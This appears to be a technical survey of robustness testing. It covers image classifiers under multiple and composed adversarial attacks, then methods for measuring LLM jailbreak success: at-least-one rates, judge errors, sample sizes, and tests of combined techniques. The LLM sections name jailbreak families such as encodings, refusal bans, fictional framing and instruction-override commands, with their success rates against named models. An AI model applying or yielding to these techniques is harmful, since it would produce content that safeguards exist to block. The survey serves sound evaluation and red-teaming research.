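Researchers often treat MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in mostly pure black and white, as an easy test. Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers on it against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ noise. Classifiers trained against a single type of noise resisted that type on 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% of digits, respectively. Classifiers trained jointly against all three resisted the union of the attacks on 49.9% (average training) and 52.4% (worst-case training) of digits, about 20 points below the 71.8% that the single-attack results suggested was possible.

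The cause was partly gradient masking, in which a classifier stays easy to fool but its gradients no longer help an attacker find the inputs that fool it. The $\ell_\infty$ limit on MNIST allows each pixel to change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. A network can block this noise with a first-layer threshold that ignores pixel values below 0.3, because background pixels start at 0 and the noise can't push them past the threshold.

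An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker may change a few pixels by more than 0.3, which easily crosses the threshold. But a gradient-based attack starts with those pixels at 0, where brightening them slightly barely affects the model's output. The gradient there is therefore zero or close to it and doesn't show which pixels to change.

Tramèr and Boneh exposed this with gradient-free attacks, which only observe the classifier's answers. The classifier trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise kept 78.1% accuracy against a gradient-based $\ell_2$ attack but 14.0% against a gradient-free one. The classifier trained on $\ell_2$ noise did slightly worse against the gradient-based attack, at 74.7%, even though it was much more robust. Against the strongest $\ell_2$ attack on each digit, it kept 71.8% accuracy, compared with 11.3% for the classifier trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise.

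Training on gradient-based attacks can therefore favor masking over real robustness, because masking gives a lower loss. Training on $\ell_2$ noise alone happened to produce real robustness. In joint training, the classifier had to learn the thresholds to resist $\ell_\infty$ noise, and these hid its weakness to the other two types of noise. The classifier from worst-case training scored 75.7% against the gradient-based $\ell_2$ attack but 56.0% once the tests included other attacks. Researchers had thought that training on a strong gradient-based attack prevented masking.

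Maini and colleagues found the same thresholds in models they trained on MNIST with average and worst-case training, and fewer in models trained on the merged attacks. Merged training reached 58.4% accuracy against the union of the three norms, compared with 42.1% for worst-case training and 34.9% for average training. It was also easier to tune. About 40% of the settings they tried for merged training gave more than 50% accuracy, while only 10% of those for worst-case training gave more than 40%.

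The reported results on CIFAR10 were 47.0% for merged training, 40.6% for average training and 34.9% for worst-case training. The two simpler methods, average and worst-case training, ranked in the opposite order from the earlier results, so neither was a safe default.

The advantage of merging did not last on CIFAR10. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) compares the methods on the same small network with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes a gradient-free one. It takes the older methods' scores from *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*. The noise limits are almost the same as those Maini and colleagues used.

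| Training on three norms | Untouched | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.6 | 40.1 |
| One norm at random for each picture | 83.9 | 40.4 |
| $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ at random | 82.2 | 42.4 |
| Merged | 81.1 | 43.9 |
| Worst case | 80.4 | 44.0 |
| RAMP | 81.2 | 44.6 |

Merged training no longer has a 12-point lead over worst-case training. The spread between runs is 0.6 to 0.8 points for every union score in the table, so the last three rows are practically tied. The earlier gap was probably due in large part to how well worst-case training was set up. Choosing one attack at random for each image takes about as much compute as training on a single attack, and scores 1.5 to 4 points lower against the union than the best methods.

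### Mixing noise with rotation

All these scores are for attackers who use one attack type per picture. Tramèr and Boneh also tested their worst-case classifiers against an attacker who splits a budget between attack types. To combine noise with rotation, this attacker tried random rotations and shifts, used the rest of the budget for noise, and kept the most damaging result.

Accuracy fell from 83.8% against the union to 62.6% against mixtures on MNIST, and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10. The theory had predicted that mixtures would be stronger for this pair, but not how much stronger.

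Mixing $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_1$ noise on CIFAR10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh interpret this as no real gain for the attacker, as one would expect if networks behave almost linearly close to each picture. The result fits that theory only approximately, since the drop amounts to 31 of the 1,000 test pictures. Some pictures may be breakable only by a mixture, or the drop may reflect additional searching, because a mixed attack is another attempt at each picture.

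### Training on sequences

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, dropped the shared budget and gave each type of change its own range. Their attacker applies up to six changes one after another, not necessarily in this order: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and $\ell_\infty$ noise. The attacker tunes the strength of each change by gradient steps, as with pixel noise.

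Six changes can follow one another in 720 orders, too many to try on every picture. Hsiung and colleagues therefore turn the choice of order into one that gradients can guide. They keep a table of weights in which $z_{ij}$ says how strongly attack $j$ figures at position $i$, with each row and column adding up to 1. At each position they apply all of the attacks and blend the resulting pictures by weight:

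$$x^{(i)}=\sum_{j} z_{ij}\,A_j\big(x^{(i-1)};\delta_j\big),\qquad x^{(0)}=x$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the strength of attack $j$. The blended picture varies smoothly with the weights, so the gradient of the loss shows which weights to increase to raise it, although the attacker would not use the blended picture itself. After each adjustment, the method rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to 1 again, and a standard assignment algorithm turns the table into a definite order.

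They then trained classifiers on the attacked pictures. Training from scratch was unstable, so they started from classifiers that already resisted $\ell_\infty$ noise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used random orders to save time, but training still took about three days on 64 graphics processors. The table shows accuracy as the attacker adds changes.

| Trained on | Untouched | Hue | + saturation | + rotation and brightness | + contrast | + $\ell_\infty$ noise |
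|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.1 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 25.8 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ noise | 62.4 | 38.1 | 33.9 | 14.4 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Sequences | 60.0 | 51.0 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

Training on sequences clearly helped. Accuracy fell only from 51.0% with one change to 38.9% with five, though accuracy on untouched photographs was 2.4 points lower than with training on noise. Training on noise alone made accuracy against the first five changes worse, at 9.0% compared with 21.1% for a network with no adversarial training. The noise-trained network's lower accuracy on untouched photographs explains only part of that difference.

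Adding the sixth change, $\ell_\infty$ noise, brought the best classifier down to 11.8% accuracy. The noise mattered more than the number of changes. Against hue, saturation and rotation together, this classifier kept 44.5% accuracy. Replacing rotation with noise reduced that to 19.2%, and adding the remaining three changes lowered it by only another 7.4 points. The three-step attack with noise reduced accuracy much more than the five-step attack without it.

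The order in which the attacker applied the changes also had a considerable effect. With all six changes, the classifier trained on sequences kept 18.5% accuracy on ImageNet when the order was random and 11.8% when the attacker optimised it. A similar classifier on CIFAR10 kept 30.0% and 18.8%. Training on optimised orders raised the CIFAR10 accuracy against such orders from 18.8% to 21.8%, but took 28 hours instead of 16.

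### What single-attack rankings miss

Hsiung and colleagues also tested whether the usual ranking of robust classifiers holds for sequences of attacks. They re-ranked the top ten CIFAR10 entries from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack with $\ell_\infty$ noise, by their accuracy under composed attacks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.36 when the attacks were in random order and 0.38 when their order was optimised.

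These correlations are low, but they come from only ten classifiers. With so few, even a correlation of 0.6 could be due to chance, so the true relationship could be absent, weak or fairly strong. The two composed rankings also agreed poorly with each other (0.16), which suggests that much of the disagreement is noise among classifiers of similar quality.

*Auto-ART* (2026) gives firmer evidence on the size of the overestimate, though for a union of norms, not sequences. Ten RobustBench models lost an average of 12.3 points when the test averaged over several norms instead of using $\ell_\infty$ alone, and 23.5 points when it took the worst result. Models trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise were consistently weakest against $\ell_1$ noise, as in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments seven years earlier.

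### Progress since 2020

RAMP starts from a problem with retraining. Jiang and Singh took a classifier that resisted $\ell_\infty$ noise and trained it on $\ell_1$ noise, and a single pass through the data destroyed much of its original robustness. Their method therefore attacks each picture in both ways and picks out those that the classifier still gets right under $\ell_\infty$ noise. On these pictures it adds a penalty when the classifier's output under $\ell_1$ noise differs from its output under $\ell_\infty$ noise:

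$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\max}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first term is the usual worst-case training loss. The second is the difference between the two outputs, weighted by $\lambda$. RAMP leaves $\ell_2$ noise out of training because, at the usual limits, mixtures of the other two types cover most of it. When they train from scratch, Jiang and Singh also run a round of ordinary training on unaltered images alongside each round of adversarial training. They add the changes from ordinary training only in layers where both rounds change the weights in a similar direction.

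With a much larger network and extra training data, RAMP reached 53.3% accuracy against the union of three norms on CIFAR10. Jiang and Singh got 51.6% from the same network by training on $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ noise, chosen at random, so most of the improvement over the 44.6% in the earlier table comes from the network and the data. RAMP made more difference on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy against the union from 23.4% to 29.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 68.4% to 66.0%.

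Results from 2026 are only slightly better. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights. Combined with RAMP on a small network, it raised union accuracy on CIFAR10 from 59.1% to 59.9% with a tight limit on $\ell_\infty$ noise, and from 37.1% to 37.5% with looser limits. These gains are about as large as the variation between RAMP's training runs.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a router to decide how to combine several specialised subnetworks for each picture. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Maini and colleagues' merged training, then six years old, scored 15.21% and 35.84% on the same tests. These scores aren't comparable with the 53.3% on CIFAR10, because the pictures, the number of classes and the networks differ.

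### When the attacks have little in common

Pixel-noise attacks under different norms are similar to one another. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, trained classifiers on CIFAR100 against a more varied set, which combined pixel noise with attacks that shift the colours of a whole picture. Two joint training methods, RAMP and MNG, each in effect learned to resist only one of the two kinds of attack. RAMP, retrained on this wider set, kept 25.5% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise, as much as a classifier trained only on that noise, but 2.9% under a colour attack. MNG kept 4.7% under the noise and 30.3% under the colour attack.

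Xie and colleagues explain the conflict through the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels. Small noise raises the loss in proportion to the overall size of $g$, while a small colour shift raises it only through the part of $g$ that lies along the directions $V$ in which colours can change. A classifier therefore needs a small $g$ to resist noise and a $g$ at right angles to $V$ to resist colour shifts.

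But the classifier also has to react to whatever distinguishes the classes. Suppose that this requires a response of at least $C$ along some direction $u$. With ordinary straight-line distance, the smallest gradient that achieves this points along $u$ and has length $C/\|u\|$. If the gradient must also be at right angles to $V$, the smallest possible length is

$$\frac{C}{\operatorname{dist}(u,V)}=\frac{1}{\sin\varphi}\cdot\frac{C}{\|u\|}$$

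where $\varphi$ is the angle between $u$ and $V$. At 30 degrees, ignoring colour doubles the classifier's sensitivity to noise. At 90 degrees it costs nothing, because the useful information has no colour in it.

The argument holds for very small changes, but real colour attacks make large ones, so it explains the direction of the conflict better than its size. It also implies that the trade-off depends on the task, because two attacks conflict to the extent that resisting one means giving up information the classifier needs to resist the other.

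Their own defence tries to avoid the conflict by sorting pictures first. Pixel noise shows up mostly as fine detail and colour shifts as broad changes, so a small network can examine a picture's frequencies and send it to a matching part of the classifier. Accuracy was 13.6% under $\ell_\infty$ noise and 37.4% under the colour attack. Against the worse of the two attacks, the defence improved on RAMP's 2.9%, but it lost nearly half of RAMP's resistance to noise. An attacker who applied both changes to one picture would leave both kinds of trace, and the defence can send the picture to only one part of the classifier.

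Attackers may also use changes that the classifier wasn't trained on. Jiang and Singh tested CIFAR10 classifiers on six such attacks: artificial fog, snow, wavy textures, elastic distortion, JPEG-like artefacts and large changes to a few pixels. RAMP's accuracy averaged 50.9% over the six, compared with 46.2% for a classifier trained only on $\ell_\infty$ noise. Against an attacker who could pick the worst of the six for each picture, accuracy was 26.1% for RAMP and 19.1% for the other classifier. Training on more kinds of noise helped somewhat against unfamiliar attacks, but an attacker who could choose among them still succeeded against RAMP on about three pictures in four.

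Jiang and Singh included one classifier that other researchers had designed to handle ordinary image corruptions such as blur and bad weather. It classified 91.1% of randomly corrupted pictures correctly, compared with 75.5% for RAMP. Its accuracy averaged 42.7% over the six attacks but fell to 0% when the attacker could choose among them.

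## Measuring a language model against many attack types

Like the last image classifier, a language model can do well on average against several attacks and still fail against an attacker who chooses among them. Testers can detect this only if they record the right data.

### What to settle before testing

To get comparable scores, a tester has to fix the harmful requests, the list of attacks, the number of tries per request, the judge, and a set of harmless requests before running any tests.

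The harmful requests should be ones that a model ought to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 requests that included one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests filed under political activities. Answering requests like these raises a model's attack success rate without showing that it is unsafe.

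The attack software also has to work properly. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolkit for such tests and reports that correcting the handling of tokens (the units in which a model reads text) raised one attack's measured success by up to 28%.

The number of attempts allowed can determine which attack looks stronger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that buries it in nested fiction. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, the rewriting attack had a 64% success rate and the fiction attack 32% when rewriting could draw up to 25 answers per request and fiction only one. When both were limited to five answers, rewriting's success rate was 16% and fiction's was 66%. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal. Attacks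 that draw the same number of answers can also differ in effort, since some compute for a long time to find a single prompt. The *AdversariaLLM* toolkit measures queries, time and computation, and separates what is used to find a prompt from what is used to sample answers to it.

The same toolkit tests for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, and 1,000 more from OR-Bench. Testers should also apply the listed attacks to harmless requests. If a model refused everything written in cipher, cipher attacks would never succeed, and the model could still answer every harmless request in plain text, so only harmless requests in cipher would reveal the over-refusal.

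### The average, the worst attack and the at-least-one rate

Suppose a tester runs $K$ attacks on $n$ harmful requests. Let $s_{ik}=1$ if attack $k$ succeeds on request $i$ within its budget, and 0 if not. The attack's success rate, $\mathrm{ASR}_k$, is the mean of $s_{ik}$ over the requests. The at-least-one rate is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_k s_{ik}$$

which is the share of requests for which any of the tested attacks works. It describes a union attack by someone who can try the whole list and recognise a success. It is also a lower bound on what a real attacker could do, who may know attacks that are not on the list. The measures always fall in the same order:

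$$\frac1K\sum_k\mathrm{ASR}_k\ \le\ \max_k\mathrm{ASR}_k\ \le\ \text{at-least-one rate}\ \le\ \sum_k\mathrm{ASR}_k$$

The separate rates don't determine the at-least-one rate. If ten attacks each succeed on 10% of requests, the at-least-one rate can range from 10%, when they all succeed on the same requests, to 100%, when each succeeds on a different tenth. A tester should report every attack's rate, the most successful attack and the at-least-one rate, and keep the full grid of $s_{ik}$ so that others can recompute them.

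An average over attacks can hide a severe weakness. For *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), Fang, Zheng and colleagues had AI agents turn 30 published attacks into working code. They then ran the attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge throughout. The table shows success rates, in percent, for three of the models.

| Model | Mean of 30 attacks | Least successful attack | Most successful attack |
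|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1 | 0 | 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8 | 50 | 100 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, completely resisted 15 of the 30 attacks. But one attack, which disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it, succeeded 82% of the time, so the at-least-one rate must be at least nine times the mean. The mean also depends on how many weak attacks the list includes. Adding 30 attacks that never work would halve it without making the model any safer.

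Different models are vulnerable to different attacks. Attacks that present the request as code or in another formal structure had an average success rate of 65.2% against GPT-5.1 and 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B. One attack succeeded on every request to Qwen3-14B and on none to GPT-OSS-120B. A tester who keeps only the attacks that worked best on the last model may miss the most effective attack on the next one. Comparisons between attacks are less reliable, because Fang and colleagues ran each attack with its own default settings, including its number of tries.

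An average success rate can understate how vulnerable a model is, even to one type of attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a made-up code. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the settings had an average success rate of 7.1% and the best one reached 52%, but for 85% of requests, at least one setting succeeded. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 2.7%, 17% and 43%.

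### Twenty string transformations

An early test of this kind used only encodings and similar changes to text. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) applied each of 20 reversible transformations, including ciphers, Morse code and reversed spelling, to 320 harmful requests. Many had low success rates on their own, but on every Claude and GPT-4o model tested, the share of requests for which at least one transformation succeeded was well above the success rate of any single transformation.

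Huang then drew 25 random compositions of these transformations for each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. A single random composition rarely worked, but with 25 attempts the success rate was 83.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 87.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88.1% for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 91.2% for Claude 3 Opus.

The 25 compositions did about as well as the 20 single transformations together, and Huang inferred that a random composition is, on average, about as effective as a single transformation. These figures therefore do not show that composing transformations made them stronger. Determining whether a particular pair is stronger than its parts requires comparing them directly.

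Huang's models are more than two years old. Against GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, Fang and colleagues measured an average of 26.0% for attacks that disguise a request and have the model reconstruct it, a group that includes encodings. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested encodings and other obfuscation in November 2026 on seven small open models about as old as Huang's. The judge found at least partly harmful content in 56% to 72% of answers, depending on the model, but rated only 7.1% of all answers as fully harmful. These results are not directly comparable with Huang's because the requests, judges and numbers of tries differ.

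### Variety or repetition

Twenty-five different compositions are also 25 tries. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $K$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p=0.07$ and $K=25$ this is $1-0.93^{25}\approx 0.84$. Success rates of 7% to 9% per try would produce all five of Huang's results, even if the variety of the compositions contributed nothing.

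Real tries are not independent, because some requests are more likely to get an answer than others. After 24 failures on one request, the next try will probably fail too. In an extreme case, an attack succeeds 70% of the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. Its average is still 7%, but 25 tries succeed on only 10% of requests. The more the requests differ, the further the actual success rate falls below the formula's result. The formula therefore gives a ceiling for an attacker who keeps repeating one attack, though an attacker who learns from each refusal could exceed it. Gray Swan's entry for GPT-6.2 Astra lists a 1.4% success rate per attempt, which gives a ceiling of about 30% after 25 tries.

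Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single $p$ with a spread of probabilities across requests. They assume that the spread follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The expected success rate after $N$ tries is then

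$$1-\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

With $\alpha=0.35$ and $\beta=4.65$, the mean is again 7%, but at least one of 25 tries succeeds on 49% of requests instead of 84%. For large $N$, the share of requests on which all $N$ tries fail shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, so halving it here takes about seven times as many tries.

Feng and colleagues fitted the curve to 100 tries per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that, against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text had a lower success rate at first than one that uses prompts from a specially trained model, but a higher one by the fifteenth try.

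To separate the effect of variety from that of repetition, a tester needs a control that repeats one attack for as many tries as the mixed attack gets. For example, a tester might have two attacks, A and B, and 24 tries per request. In one case, each attack succeeds 10% of the time on every request. In the other, A succeeds 20% of the time on half of the requests and never on the rest, while B succeeds 20% of the time on only the other half. Each attack's average success rate is 10% in both cases.

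| | Twelve tries of each attack | A repeated 24 times |
|---|---|---|
| Every request equally open to A and B | 92% | 92% |
| Half open only to A, half only to B | 93% | 50% |

The mixed attack gives almost the same result either way. Only the control shows whether the attacks succeed on different requests.

For a list of 25 attacks, the tester would run each once per request and measure the share of requests on which at least one succeeds. The tester would then compare this with the same measure for 25 runs of a single attack, using the same requests, judge and model settings. The repeated attack should be the one that does best over 25 tries, and the tester should choose it on a separate set of requests so that luck doesn't favour it. An attack picked at random from the list is too weak a comparison. Trying 25 attacks once each is always at least as good, on average, as repeating a random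 one of them 25 times, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The mixture would therefore score higher even if only one of its attacks ever succeeded.

Repeated attempts also need a chance of succeeding where the first one failed. Huang defined success by the model's answer at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most likely next token. Resending an identical prompt at this setting adds almost nothing, although Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, saw slight variation in some models. Both sides of the comparison should use the deployed product's temperature. If an attack includes a random step, such as having another model reword the request, each repeat should run that step again.

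A second control repeats the plain request with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues did this 50 times per request with Llama 2 7B and got at least one answer that their judge counted as harmful for 83% of requests. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on this model and less than 60% for many of the others, after about 50 tries each. Chouldechova and colleagues used a temperature of 2.0, which is unusually high. Nguyen and colleagues asked the same model each of 50 plain requests 100 times at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. The success rate was 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model judged the answers against detailed criteria, and roughly 42% when one of the researchers read them.

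Without such controls, evidence that variety helps can be ambiguous. Maple and colleagues used three different sets of instructions for a model that writes jailbreaks. With one round of writing against Mistral-7B, the sets succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and for 48% of requests at least one set succeeded. They conclude that the three sets complement one another. But three independent tries at those rates would together succeed on $1-0.81\times0.83\times0.76\approx49\%$ of requests, and three runs of the same instructions might do about as well.

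### When the judge is wrong

Let $h$ be the share of answers that are really harmful. If a judge flags a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected reported rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot h+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-h)$$

The share of harmful answers that a judge misses and the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags can both vary from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful answers 50% of the time and the judge labels about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The reported rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more answers than it wrongly flags for the first model and does the opposite for the second.

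When a model seldom gives harmful answers, false alarms can make up most of its measured attack success rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave to a suffix attack. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the answers (4.6%) harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a similar share, 5.6%, but it missed 35 of the 48 and flagged 45 others. Many of these false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

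The choice of judge could also reverse the ranking of the two models. The success rate was 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3 when judged by the moderation tool, but 4.4% and 1.9% when judged by a classifier made for the HarmBench collection. The rates based on the researcher's labels, 4.2% and 5.0%, were not clearly different. Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

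A small defect in a judge can greatly distort the measured attack success rate. Niloy and Rahaman's simpler judge, which searched for refusal phrases, put the rate at 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Its phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, but Llama-3.1-8B often wrote "can't" with a curly one. At least 49 of the 102 responses it counted as successful attacks on that model were refusals. A judge that assessed the content of the responses put the rates at 17.2% and 18.4%.

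The scoring method can also change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues found that, of eight attacks, translating requests into rarely used languages had the highest success rate when scored by refusal phrases (96.0%) and the lowest when scored by the language model with detailed criteria (2.7%). In 31 of the 50 answers they read, the attacked model had only translated the request back into English. Scoring by refusal phrases can overrate any attack that disguises text, because the model may decode the request without answering it.

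The at-least-one rate magnifies the effect of false alarms, since every try gives the judge another chance to make one. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless answer with an independent 2% chance, it will flag at least one of 25 harmless answers about 40% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that makes very many tries had the highest success rate. Multiplying each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful moved that attack to last place. This correction is rough, because a request with several flagged answers is more likely to have a truly harmful one than a request with only one flagged answer.

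The title refers to the judges' accuracy, which was close to chance against 6,642 human labels. But people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged, so the result covers doubtful cases, not the many obvious refusals. It is compatible with Wan and colleagues' finding that all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The low accuracy is still a problem when testing a strong model, because its few apparent failures are mostly doubtful cases.

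Judges also miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 answers with human labels. Three general-purpose language models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97%, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. People should therefore check a sample of both flagged and unflagged answers from each model and each attack. For the at-least-one rate, they should read the flagged answers for every request counted as a success, and the tester should keep collecting answers after the first flag.

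Some judges give different verdicts when they grade the same response more than once. Monteuuis and colleagues found that attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when a judge had to return ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removed the difference, which makes verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose one attack succeeds on 6 of 40 requests (15%) and another on 9 of 40 (22.5%). The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for proportions, runs from 7% to 29% for the first and from 12% to 37% for the second. The data are compatible with either attack being better.

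Overlapping intervals don't always rule out a real difference. When both attacks use the same requests, McNemar's test is a sharper check. It uses only the requests on which exactly one attack succeeded. In this example, the strongest possible evidence of a difference would be three requests on which only the second attack worked and none on which only the first did. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided a quarter of the time. Significance at the usual 5% level requires at least six such requests, all favouring the same attack, which is a difference of 15 points with 40 requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 15% and 22.5%, a tester would need about 420 requests per attack if each attack used separate requests. Using the same requests for both can reduce that number if the attacks tend to succeed on the same ones.

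Adding more tries per request does not replace testing more requests. Running 25 tries on each of 40 requests yields 1,000 answers, but the share of requests with at least one successful try is still based on only 40 yes-or-no outcomes. Even an attack that fails on all 40 requests could have a true success rate of nearly 9%.

Testing many attacks also tends to exaggerate the strength of the worst one, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If 30 attacks each had a true success rate of 10% and were each tested on 40 requests, with luck affecting each attack separately, there would be a 72% chance that at least one scored 20% or more. Rerunning the highest-scoring attack on fresh requests gives a fairer estimate of its strength.

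## Testing whether a combination is stronger than its parts

People who attack language models by hand often mix techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) labelled the techniques in recorded jailbreak attempts by human participants, and most attempts received more than one label. This doesn't show that combinations are stronger, because a combined prompt may succeed through one technique while the others add nothing or make it less effective. Testing for this requires comparing the combination with its parts, which few published studies do completely.

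### Early combined attacks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested about thirty attacks on 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand. One attack combined three simple ones in a single prompt: an instruction about how the answer should begin, a ban on the usual wording of refusals, and Base64, a standard way of encoding text. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures, assuming that three separate tries succeed independently.

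| Success rate (%) | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed opening | 22 | 0 |
| Ban on refusal wording | 25 | 16 |
| Encoding | 34 | 38 |
| All three in one prompt | 56 | 66 |
| Three separate tries, if independent | 61 | 48 |

The combined prompt succeeded more often than any of its parts on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. On GPT-4, it did no better than three independent tries would have. On Claude v1.3, it did better than that, but its 66% success rate comes from 32 requests and has a 95% interval of 48% to 80%, so the gain is uncertain. Longer combinations succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3. None of the combinations worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not read the encoded text.

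The same experiments include a clearer case of two changes strengthening each other. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time and encoding only the answer 6%, but encoding both succeeded 34% of the time. Even if the two partial versions had worked on different requests, trying both would have succeeded on only 16%. On Claude v1.3, the three rates were 0%, 3% and 38%.

In *H4RM3L*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) automated the search for combinations. They designed a small programming language for writing attacks as sequences of text transformations, and had a language model write new sequences modelled on earlier successful ones. They tested six models on 50 requests, and the best sequence for each model succeeded on between 44% (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 94% (GPT-4o) of them. These rates were 10 to 50 percentage points higher than those of the best published attack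 they tried on the same model. The best sequences for one model were rarely as effective on the others.

Across 10,460 sequences of transformations, the average success rate generally rose with length. Doumbouya and colleagues took this as evidence that combining attacks makes them stronger. But the search built new sequences from successful old ones, so longer sequences may also have gone through more rounds of selection. Comparing sequences by length doesn't test whether any of them works better than its individual steps. The scores were noisy too, because the search tried each sequence on only five requests. An attack that works 10% of the time has an 8% chance of scoring 40% or more on five requests.

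### All ordered pairs of twelve transformations

Bugnot and colleagues compared each of the 132 ordered pairs of their twelve transformations with its two parts. A pair had to pass two tests.

Completeness requires both changes to be recognisable in the final prompt. Language-model classifiers decided this, and agreed with human labels 91.67% of the time on 266 combined prompts. Validity requires the pair to succeed more often than either transformation alone. Let $C$ be the set of requests on which both changes survive. The pair passes if

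$$\mathrm{ASR}(t_2\circ t_1\mid C)\;>\;\max\{\mathrm{ASR}(t_1),\,\mathrm{ASR}(t_2)\}$$

An answer counted as a success only if one classifier found it unsafe and another found that it did what the original request asked.

For each model, Bugnot and colleagues discarded the pairs with fewer surviving prompts than the median pair, which had 134 out of 520 for DeepSeek's model. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) then passed both tests. Because the filter had removed about half of all pairs, the pass rate among the rest was about twice as high.

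A pair could keep both changes and still rarely succeed. Pairs that combined a command to ignore earlier instructions with scrambling, translation, encryption or paraphrasing kept both changes on an average of 338 requests each, but succeeded on only 0.76% of those requests.

Bugnot and colleagues report that no pair helped on all three models. For example, following a false claim about ethics with examples of compliance helped on DeepSeek's model and GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4 Turbo. One of their tables marks a gain on all three models for the same false claim followed by fictional framing. But they also report that every such pair did worse than fiction alone, so the table probably counts gains over the false claim alone.

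A pair of transformations is stronger than its parts only if it succeeds more often than each of them does alone. Telling GPT-4 Turbo that it has special privileges succeeded 2.8% of the time, while fictional framing succeeded 46.6% of the time, far above the 7.0% to 14.8% average of all twelve transformations. If combining the two succeeded 30% of the time, the pair would be more than ten times as successful as the privileges alone. But it would be 16.6 points less successful than fiction alone, so an attacker would do better to leave the privileges out.

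### How far to trust the 5% to 14%

Bugnot and colleagues scored pairs only on the requests where both changes survived, but scored single transformations on all 520. The surviving requests may be unusually easy or hard, which would bias the comparison. Suppose a single transformation succeeds on 52 of the 520 requests, or 10%, and 30 of those successes fall among the 150 requests on which a certain pair survives. If the pair succeeds on 24 of the 150, it passes because its 16% success rate is higher than 10%, even though the single transformation succeeded on 20% of the same 150 requests. If the surviving requests are unusually hard, a pair that is stronger than its parts can fail. Rescoring each single transformation on the pair's surviving requests would remove the bias, and the necessary answers already exist.

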